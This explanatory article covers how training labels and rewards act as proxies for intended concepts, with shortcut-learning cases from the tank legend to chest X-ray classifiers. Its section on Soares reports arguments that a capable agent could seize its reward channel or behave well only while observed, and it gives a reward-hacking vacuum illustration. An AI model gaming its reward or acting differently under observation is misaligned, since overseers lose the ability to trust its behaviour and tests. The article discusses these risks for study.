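# When training data teaches the wrong thing: labels as proxies for the intended concept

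## What does it mean to say that training data is a proxy?

In machine learning, a computer system learns a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Most often, each example has a label, a recorded answer such as "spam" or "not spam", and training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The designers usually have a different goal, such as a filter that stops unwanted mail or a scan reader that finds disease. The labels are called a proxy because they stand in for that goal, much as an exam grade stands in for knowing the subject.

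The target concept is what the designers want the system to recognise or pursue. The proxy label is the recorded answer, rating or reward that training uses in its place. The learned rule is the input-output rule the system has actually acquired by the end of training. The learned rule can differ from the target concept without anyone noticing, because training and ordinary testing both compare the rule with the labels rather than with the target concept.

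### Learning from labelled examples

Learning from labelled examples goes by the name of supervised learning. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, describe it as an optimisation problem. An example is a pair: an instance x (say, an email) and a label y (say, +1 for spam and −1 for everything else). A loss function puts a price on each possible mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss of a rule f over the n examples in hand is its empirical risk:

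R_S(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training searches a family of candidate rules for one that makes this number small.

One of the oldest ways to do this is Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, which is simple enough to run by hand. Rosenblatt built it to sort images, but it works on words too. The perceptron gives every word a weight, starting at zero, and scores an email by adding up the weights of its words. A positive score means spam. Whenever the label times the score is below 1, the perceptron adds the label to the weight of each word in that email.

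Suppose the first email reads "free prize" and has the label +1. Its score is 0, so "free" and "prize" each go up to 1. The next email reads "free lunch on Friday" and has the label −1. Its score is 1, which has the wrong sign, so every word in it goes down by 1. "Free" returns to 0, while "lunch", "on" and "Friday" fall to −1. Both emails' scores now have the correct sign, so training stops. But "Claim your prize on Friday" scores −1 and goes to the inbox.

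The procedure does arithmetic on words, and only the labels connect it to the concept of spam. With thousands of emails, the weight on "Friday" would probably shrink to near zero, since Fridays turn up in both kinds of mail. More data of the same sort would not remove a feature that accompanies the label throughout the collection. Modern systems have vastly more weights than this toy example, but the way they are trained is closely related. Hardt and Recht class the perceptron as an instance of the stochastic gradient method, which is still the main way of training models in machine learning.

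What the owner of a spam filter cares about is mail that has not arrived yet. So Hardt and Recht also define the risk, R(f), which is the expected loss on a fresh case from the same population as the examples. Nobody can compute it directly, and they offer an identity that they cheerfully call a tautology:

R(f) = R_S(f) + (R(f) − R_S(f))

The part in brackets is the generalisation gap. Both the empirical risk and this gap have to be small. A filter that had memorised its training emails would have zero empirical risk but could have a very large gap. A filter that let every message through would be useless, even though it would have hardly any gap. In their words, empirical risk "serves as a proxy for the risk", so the method already contains a proxy, regardless of where the labels came from.

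The standard way to estimate the risk is a held-out test. The developers set aside some of the labelled emails before training and count the filter's errors on them afterwards.

### Learning from reward

Some tasks can't be labeled with a right answer for each case. Nobody can list the correct next movement for every position of a robot vacuum cleaner, but anyone can weigh the dust in the bag. Reinforcement learning uses measurements like that to train a system, called an agent. After each action, the situation changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that lead to more reward over time more frequent. Unlike a label, a reward only grades what the agent did, so the agent has to try different actions to find out which ones lead to more reward.

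A reward can miss the target concept just as a label can. Suppose a robot vacuum is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, while its owner wants a clean floor. The reward matches the owner's goal as long as the vacuum doesn't empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again.

Developers have no direct way to measure the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so they collect human judgements, commonly by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer. They then train a model, called a reward model, to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The reward model is trained by supervised learning, with the raters' choices as its labels, and its scores then serve as the reward for training another model. The raters' choices stand in for quality, and the scores that the second model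 is trained to raise stand in for those choices. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once someone optimises it.

### Three places where things come apart

The spam filter is enough to show all of them.

**The label does not measure the target concept.** Suppose a spam filter's training labels come from a "report spam" button. People press it on newsletters they signed up for and got tired of, but not on scams that fool them. A filter that predicted the button perfectly would make no errors as measured by its training labels, yet it would block legitimate newsletters and deliver the most convincing scams.

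Proxy labels are normal. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a measurement process, in which each label reflects both the property of interest and the labeller's cognitive, contextual and social circumstances. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they turn a fuzzy concept into something a model can predict. They made do with the data they had and tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. Only validity concerns whether the label measures the right thing. If a candidate label proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. This is a sensible way to get a project finished, but it favours labels that are easy to predict, which may not be the ones closest to the concept.

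**The learned rule matches the labels only on the cases collected.** Suppose the labels are all correct, but every email came from one English firm that never received a legitimate message in Portuguese. The rule "Portuguese means spam" fits the whole collection. If a filter learns that rule and the firm sells the filter to a company with customers in Lisbon, it will block legitimate email. A change like this between the cases a system is trained on and the cases it handles in use is called a distribution shift.

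Such shifts are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the software that courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use to make predictions about people. Many public bodies lack the data or staff to train their own system, so they use a publicly available one or buy one from a vendor. According to Liu and colleagues, developers have usually built the model for a different population, task or environment from the one where it is used. Buyers therefore cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures.

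**Putting a model to use changes the cases it receives.** Once the spam filter is running, spammers see their messages fail and start writing "pr1ze" instead of "prize". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classes this as an adversarial feedback loop, or strategic classification, in which people who can react to a model's decisions do so, and this changes the data.

A prediction can change the outcome it forecasts even without an adversary. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up, making the prediction wrong. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic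 forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it was about.

Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed source of cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the cases that arise once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, the error that θ will show after deployment splits in two:

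Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)))

The first term is the candidate's error under present conditions, and learning normally means lowering this error. The term in brackets is how much the candidate's own influence on the world changes that error. A platform can therefore improve its predictions by understanding its users better, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second method steering.

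Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining on fresh cases. When the loss function is well-behaved and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model, repeated retraining provably settles on a stable point, a model that is optimal for the data it has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Retraining on the incoming data leaves the model unchanged, even though a better model may exist.

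In reinforcement learning this feedback is there from the first day of training, since the agent's own actions decide which situations it sees next.

### What a held-out test measures

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which a score on held-out data is a valid measure of expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be independent samples from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under those conditions, the test reliably exposes a filter that has only memorised its training emails.

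A held-out test estimates expected error, the average of loss(f(X), Y), where Y is the label, so it measures agreement with the labels rather than with the target concept. If the training labels came from the spam button, so did the held-out ones, and a filter that has learned the habits of people who press the button will still score well. The test also can't measure reactions to the filter, because the held-out emails were collected before it had blocked anything. It does check whether the learned rule matches the labels beyond the training examples, but only on new cases from the same source, so held-out mail from the English firm can't show how the filter handles messages from customers in Lisbon.

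Some invented numbers make the bookkeeping plain. Say the filter errs on 2% of held-out emails. At the company with Portuguese customers it errs on 7%, going by what the staff there report as spam. Someone then reads through the same mail with care, decides which messages really were unwanted, and finds that the filter errs on 10%. Leaving chance variation aside:

10% (error that matters) = 2% (held-out error) + 5% (different cases) + 3% (label versus target concept)

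Only the 2% was known before the sale. The other two terms could have been small or even negative, but the held-out score gives no information about their size. They can also change once spammers start to adapt.

There is decent evidence that absolute scores don't transfer well between datasets. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that model accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets, though model rankings do to a surprising degree. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ as much as possible from the image collection ImageNet in everything but size, retrained the main image models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Held-out tests have therefore been a good guide to which method is better, but not to how often a filter will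 be wrong once deployed, which is what someone about to deploy it needs to know. For language models, the independence condition is also doubtful, because they train on huge crawls of the web and, as Hardt notes, evaluators can't know what a given model has already seen.

### Soares and inductive value learning

A mail filter with a bad rule misplaces some mail. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares asked what happens when a system learns a goal from labelled data and is far more capable than its makers. Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and it came out as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda. A workshop on AI ethics at the IJCAI-16 conference accepted a revised version the following year, according to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015).

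The paper opens with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping human test subjects. Soares argued that even a system clever enough to work out what its makers meant would have no reason to act on it unless they had built it to. Writing out the full goal by hand seemed hopeless to him, but formally defining a cat in a video seems hopeless too, and trained systems recognise cats. He called the same use of training, applied to outcomes instead of images, "inductive value learning". He imagined a system that builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. Labelled training data adjust the ratings. He thought a reward signal would not work instead, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would behave as intended only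 until it gained control of the channel that delivers the reward.

In this design the system acts on the rule it has learned, so it will work to bring about any outcome it overrates. Testing helps less than one would hope because, as with any held-out test, the designers will probably leave out of the test whatever dimension of value they left out of the training set. Soares added that a system might pass every test because it knew it was being observed.

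The paper supports all of this with argument rather than experiments, and its two central examples are illustrations. The first is the story of a classifier that was supposed to spot tanks among trees but had picked up the brightness of the photographs. Soares used it to warn that training data can fit a rule nobody intended, and that in value learning such a mistake could be dangerous and hard to notice. The second is about a machine that learns to produce diamond and then replaces its atomic model of physics with a nuclear one. Soares used it to show that the system must also be able to find what its labels refer to after its picture of the world has changed. When Soares announced the paper online, in a post also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, one reader complained that it stated theorems, common beliefs in the field and doubtful guesses with much the same confidence, and Soares reworded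 some of the passages.

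## Did the tank story happen, and what real cases resemble it?

The tank story probably never happened, at least not as people tell it. But researchers have documented several classifiers that went wrong in much the same way, and some of those cases include good measurements.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, printed the version that Soares cites. In the early days of the perceptron, the army wants a neural network that can spot tanks partly hidden behind trees. The researchers photograph a wood without tanks, and then the same wood with tanks among the trees. The network learns to separate the two sets, and it also correctly classifies pictures that the researchers had kept out of training. As a further check, they take more pictures in the same wood, and now the network can't tell tanks from plain trees. Eventually somebody notices that the first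 pictures with tanks were taken in sunshine and those without tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from one without them.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the tank story a "legend" and used it to argue that a network would have to share a great deal with a human being, including an upbringing, before it generalised the way people do. They added that one could equally well say the network had followed a different definition of the category all along.

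Soares's version has the weather reversed, with the empty forest in sun and the tanks under cloud, but this doesn't affect his argument. His source may be Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at MIRI, who published a version with the same reversal in 2008.

### Why the held-out test passes

The Dreyfus version gives no number of photographs. Yudkowsky's has 200 photographs, according to Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects tellings of the story from several decades. Half of them show tanks, and the researchers set aside 50 of each kind for the test.

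In the Dreyfus version, the rule "sunny means tank" classifies all 100 training photographs correctly. The held-out half contains 50 photographs of tanks in sunshine and 50 of empty woods under cloud, so the rule also scores 100 out of 100 on those. A rule that recognised tanks would get the same score. A rule with a 3% error rate would get through 100 photographs without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the researchers can be fairly sure that the network makes few errors on photographs from those two days. Another 20,000 photographs from the same two days would make them surer of that, but wouldn't show which rule the network had learned.

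"Sunny means tank" is a shortcut, a learned rule that fits the training data through a feature unrelated to the target concept. The researchers need a distinguishing case to expose it, one in which the shortcut and the target concept give different answers. A tank under cloud or an empty wood in sunshine would work, but the 200 photographs include neither.

Now let a fraction p of new photographs contain tanks and a fraction q be sunny, with no connection between the two. The rule is right on sunny tanks and on cloudy empty woods:

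accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If half the photographs contain tanks and the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present, a rule that classifies by weather alone is right 50% of the time, however many of the photographs are sunny. With 50 photographs of tanks and 50 of empty woods, half of each taken in sunshine, the rule gets 25 of each right and the other 50 wrong. This matches the drop to chance accuracy described in the story.

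### Where the story came from

Branwen looked for a primary source for the tank story, as several other people had over more than half a decade, and found none. People who give a source when they tell the story usually cite a recent one, such as Dreyfus, which can't be traced to anything earlier.

The tellings also contradict each other on nearly everything. They put the project in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War. The network separates tanks from trees, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. It actually learns the colour of the sky, the angle of the shadows, the sharpness of the photographs or, in Marvin Minsky's telling, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers find out within hours, during a demonstration for the military, or when robot tanks start firing on hazy days. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with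 pigeons in place of the network. Some versions describe a different fault, ordinary memorisation, because the network already fails on the held-out pictures.

There was, however, a real tank project at the company Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked in 1962 and 1963 on a layered network for recognising tanks in aerial photographs. They published a paper on it in 1964, with image counts similar to those in the legend. No failure appears in the paper or in Kanal's 1991 recollections. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised funding then went to a group with a different technology.

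Their preprocessing also makes the legend's failure unlikely. A 1962 report from the same project describes an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point of an image with its neighbours. If a pixel has brightness 100 and its four neighbours are all at 80, the result is 4 × 100 − 4 × 80 = 80. If the whole picture gets brighter by 50, the result is 4 × 150 − 4 × 130, which is still 80. The report says the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so a network given only the output can't sort pictures by overall brightness. This is a weaker argument against the Dreyfus version, in which the network picks up shadows, because shadows have edges and the Laplacian keeps edges. But Branwen adds that the photographs appear to come from similar, possibly controlled, lighting conditions, which would make shadows an unlikely cue too.

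The other piece of evidence is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in February 2013. Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had listened to a talk about a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He didn't mention anyone checking this. Branwen reasons that Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would have heard if someone had proved him right.

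In Branwen's reconstruction, somebody presents Kanal and Randall's early work around 1960 to 1963, and Fredkin raises his objection, which no one in the room can settle. People repeat the objection as a clever point about method, and the possible flaw becomes an actual one in the retelling. The researchers can't easily correct the rumour because the Army has classified their results. Each teller adds an explanation of where the brightness came from and how anyone found out that the network detected nothing else. Eventually a version reaches Hubert Dreyfus, already a well-known critic of AI, and his article and a book of the same year spread it around the world. Branwen concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told".

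The link between Fredkin's meeting and Kanal and Randall is a guess, since Fredkin named no speaker and was recalling something from fifty years before. Others also worked on similar problems. Dobson, in *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences* (2024), notes that researchers at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory used Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron to interpret military reconnaissance photographs. It is therefore possible that a forgotten project had a real brightness problem. Branwen replies that a declassified report or a spin-off would probably have turned up by now. That seems right, though it makes the story unlikely rather than impossible.

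### Bubbles in the alcohol

The closest real match to the tank story comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes. Dietterich's group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. They kept the specimens in vials of alcohol, with each class in its own box, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days, so the photographs of each class had distinctive bubbles.

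The classifier did surprisingly well. Then the group made a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that most influence the output, and found that the classifier relied on the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had picked vials at random from all the boxes, each day's bubbles would have been spread over many classes and would not have predicted any of them, even if nobody had thought of bubbles beforehand.

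Dietterich's account is believable because it is first-hand and describes a mistake he found embarrassing, but it includes no accuracy figures. Such figures are available for similar cases in medicine.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested them on patients outside the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

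A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. One trained at NIH scored 0.750 on NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. A network trained on data from both scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed patients from the two. That score overstates the improvement, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of the test set and 0.733 on the NIH part.

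It could do better on the mixture than on either half because pneumonia was so unevenly spread. In the Mount Sinai data 34.2% of X-rays had the label, against 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues also scored a rule that ignored the image entirely and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861. One can roughly check this by hand. Going by those percentages, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares:

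(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

So knowing the hospital was more informative than either single-hospital network's output. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens wouldn't have hidden the hospital, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

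None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital, so the team ran an experiment. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. Only the split between the two institutions varied. These are the AUCs:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | New patients from the same two institutions | Patients in Indiana |
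|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the held-out test and the worse it did in Indiana. This is about as close as anyone has come to running the tank story as an experiment. Its main weakness is that the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% intervals around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Still, the effect was in the same direction in all four unbalanced groups.

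The failure was milder than the one in the tank story. The network trained on both institutions' full data scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below the 0.931 it scored on data from those two institutions. But 0.815 was still far above chance and no worse than the scores of the networks trained on one institution (0.756 and 0.725), so the network had evidently learned something about lungs as well.

Even when all the data comes from one hospital, a network can use an X-ray's source as a clue to the diagnosis. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly sorted all 6,254 test images by department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only when they went through the images by hand.

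### COVID-19: two sources, two labels

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so many developers combined positive images from one collection with negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then matched the label perfectly, as the weather does in the tank story.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. The positives were 408 X-rays from websites and figures in scientific publications, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. A network trained on part of this data did very well on the rest, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team checked some other explanations for the drop, and found the same drop with simpler models and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist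 had seen signs of the disease in it.

Next they edited images to see what the network responded to. They took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the markers that indicate left and right. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million, and it cut the positive image's odds by a factor of nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. These edits cover only a few images, but unlike a saliency map, they show that changing the marker changes the network's prediction.

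Testing the network in another region had revealed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss shortcuts that exist in both places. For instance, differences in how patients stood in front of the machine appeared in both the first dataset and the Spanish one. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the network's performance. They measured a loss of half that performance, but the rest of their conclusion is an inference, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

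It matters who puts the data together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes tests of several COVID-19 collections for two cues, sharpness and contrast. The tests found both cues in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, though this doesn't rule out other shortcuts in those three. In the experiments by DeGrave and colleagues, a network trained on the Spanish data also did badly elsewhere, although the positives and negatives in that data came from the same region. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found no clinically viable X-ray or scan models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as one major reason.

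### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in the NIH data come from patients who already have a drain, which is much easier to see than a thin rim of air. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the drain and then, in an emergency department, miss pneumothorax in the patients who need help most because they haven't been treated yet. They didn't test this. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for finding shortcuts, lists drains among the documented examples in medical imaging.

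Suppose 80 of every 100 pneumothorax X-rays in a hospital's archive show a drain. A program that detects only drains would find 80% of the cases in a held-out test. It would probably do about as well on the archive of a hospital in another country, because doctors there use drains too. It would find none of the cases among untreated patients, who don't have drains. Unlike in the pneumonia case, testing at new hospitals doesn't expose the problem. Evaluators need to test the program on untreated patients.

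### Rulers and purple ink

It can be hard to tell whether a cue is a shortcut. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious patch of skin with a purple pen. In a 2019 study that Branwen discusses, Winkler and colleagues gave a commercial skin-cancer program photographs of the same patches with and without such marks. They found that the ink raised the program's estimate of how likely a patch was to be malignant. The press reported something similar about rulers in the training images of a classifier by Esteva and colleagues. Dermatologists tend to measure only patches that worry them, so rulers in the images were correlated with cancer.

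Branwen doubts, with reason, that these cases are the straightforward failures people often describe. The ink mark reflects a doctor's concern, which is evidence that the patch may be malignant. Suppose that in some clinic 30% of marked patches turn out to be malignant, compared with 5% of unmarked ones. A program that took the ink into account would make fewer mistakes there than one that ignored it. Winkler and colleagues showed that the ink changes the output, which doesn't establish that it makes the program less accurate in use.

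Whether the program's response to ink is a problem depends on where people use it. If the clinic starts marking every patch for its records, the ink will no longer indicate suspicion, but the program will still raise its estimates. A photo of a mole taken at home has no ink, so the program may underestimate the danger. A dermatologist who drew the mark learns little from an estimate that reflects their own suspicion. Branwen suggests a field trial that runs the program in various hospitals and follows every patient until it is clear whether the patch was malignant. A large drop from the program's original accuracy would suggest that something had gone wrong, possibly because of the ink.

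### Should people keep telling it?

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a parable. Students can't learn from a made-up story how often such mistakes happen or how much damage they do, and people who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test their tools on. Real examples can also turn into legends. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would notice with the help of LIME, a tool that shows what a classifier's answer depends on. By 2017 a blogger was describing the result as an accident.

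Branwen also objects that the story makes people complacent, because it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are obvious and a bit funny. The medical cases support his objection, because the pneumonia networks lost only part of their accuracy in new places, which is much harder to notice than a sudden failure to find tanks.

These cases fit less well with Branwen's view that biased datasets are neither a very common nor a very serious problem in practice. Branwen gives technical reasons why a modern network would be unlikely to rely on overall brightness, and points to a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another collection of photographs but stayed well above zero. That may be good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but in a hospital, a loss of the size that DeGrave and colleagues measured could decide whether the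 software is usable. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were research models that were never used to treat patients, however, so they largely fail to meet Branwen's request for a long list of deployed systems ruined by biased data.

Branwen also expects the problem to be self-limiting in systems that keep learning, since every error supplies a new counterexample. But someone has to find the error and record it. If an emergency department sends home a patient with a collapsed lung and the patient then goes to a different hospital, the first hospital may never correct the label on its X-ray.

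Branwen worries more about a system with perfectly good data and a badly chosen objective. More data doesn't help there, and a better learning algorithm makes the outcome worse. Soares used the tank story to introduce the same worry. The pneumonia experiment would now be a better introduction because it has real measurements behind it, though neither it nor the legend is evidence about systems that pursue goals.

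The story hasn't worked very well as a warning either. Dietterich knew it and still made what he called "the oldest mistake in the book", training a classifier that relied on bubbles in the photographs.

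## Why does a learner pick the unintended rule when both fit the data?

An enormous number of rules fit any finite set of examples, so the examples alone don't determine which of the two a learner picks. In a neural network, the choice depends mostly on the network's design and the way training adjusts it. Both make the network more likely to use features that are easy to learn, which are often not the ones the designers intended.

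### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every case. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. If 1,000 different cases are labeled correctly, a rule can still assign either answer to each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, fit every label. On any one of those 24 cases, half of these rules assign yes and half assign no. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is consistent with more than one theory. A photograph has far more than ten features, and nobody labels 98% of all possible photographs, so far more rules fit a real dataset.

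Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus made a similar point just before they told the tank story, in a passage that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints. They noted that the number sequences on intelligence tests all have more than one possible continuation. Most people continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, but 31 is also right if each number is the most regions a circle can be divided into by joining points on it with straight lines. People usually agree on an answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network may not share that sense, so the Dreyfuses could say that the tank network had perhaps had another definition of the category all along. That definition worked as well as the army's on the training photographs.

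Machine learning researchers now have two names for this problem, one of which is shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. They argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that it may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. The Soviet army's anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which Branwen lists among real cases, would be a biological example. Their trainers used Soviet tanks, and in battle the dogs went for Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they had learned the smell of the fuel.

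The other name is underspecification, a term that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought into wide use. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many rules with equally good held-out scores. Developers might run the same procedure twice from different random starting weights and get two systems that test equally well but behave differently in use. Unlike a shortcut, which is a fault in a particular learned rule, underspecification is a property of the procedure that produced the rule.

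### Cows, camels and backgrounds

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape gives the right answer in 900. In the other 100, an odd angle or a rock behind the animal makes it look like the other species.

A rule based on background is right 95% of the time, and a rule based on shape is right 90% of the time. A learner that can use only one cue and picks the rule with the fewest errors will pick the background rule. That rule also scores about 95% on held-out photographs from the same collection. On photographs from zoos, where the background has nothing to do with the animal, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule would have stayed at 90%.

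A learner that can use both cues still gets the highest accuracy on this collection by always following the background. If the cues go wrong independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of photographs, while the shape is right and the background wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When the two disagree, the background is right about two times in three (9.5/14 = 68%).

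The learner has worked as it should here, because the background predicts these labels better than shape does. Recognizing that the background shouldn't count requires outside knowledge of what a cow is. If shape gave the right answer in 990 photographs instead of 900, a learner that went purely by accuracy would use shape, but a neural network might still use the background, and error counts alone couldn't explain why.

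### How easily a network learns a feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it forecasts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network picks it up. Grass fills most of a photograph, while a camel's hump may take up a small patch, so the background could be more available even where the shape is more predictive. The researchers varied each property independently in artificial data and found that availability can outweigh predictivity. On more natural image datasets, standard vision networks relied on features outside the target concept more than the statistics alone would justify.

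Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proposed ways to measure both properties on real photographs in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They call predictivity "predictability" and define it as the average of the label times the feature, with answers coded as +1 and −1. In the cow photographs, the background's predictability is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the shape's is 0.80.

Availability takes more explaining. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table K with one entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry tells how much a small training step on one example shifts the network's output on the other. If a step on one picture of a cow on grass also raises the "cow" score of all the others on grass, those entries are large. For a feature that assigns the answers g to the training examples, availability is

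A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

which is high when examples that share an answer under g also have large entries with one another.

The same table determines how fast a network learns, at least for a very wide network trained on squared error. K breaks down into patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ (its eigenvalue). After training for a time t at learning rate η, the share of the error remaining along a pattern is e^(−ηλt). Suppose the background's pattern has strength 10 and the shape's has strength 1. By the time training has cut the background error to 5% of its initial value, 74% of the shape error remains.

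A head start wouldn't matter much if the shape eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues showed that in a linear network, one without the bends that let a network learn curved boundaries, the imbalance can outlast training. They modelled the data as clusters, most of them made up of examples that fit the shortcut. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the finished network gives to a cluster's direction has the size

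w = π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average spread within clusters. Let cows on grass make up 47.5% of the data and cows on sand 2.5%, both at distance 1. With a spread of 1, the weights come to 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of thirteen to one. With a spread of 0.001 they come to 0.998 and 0.96, and the imbalance has practically gone. So the size of a cluster matters to the finished network because real examples are scattered.

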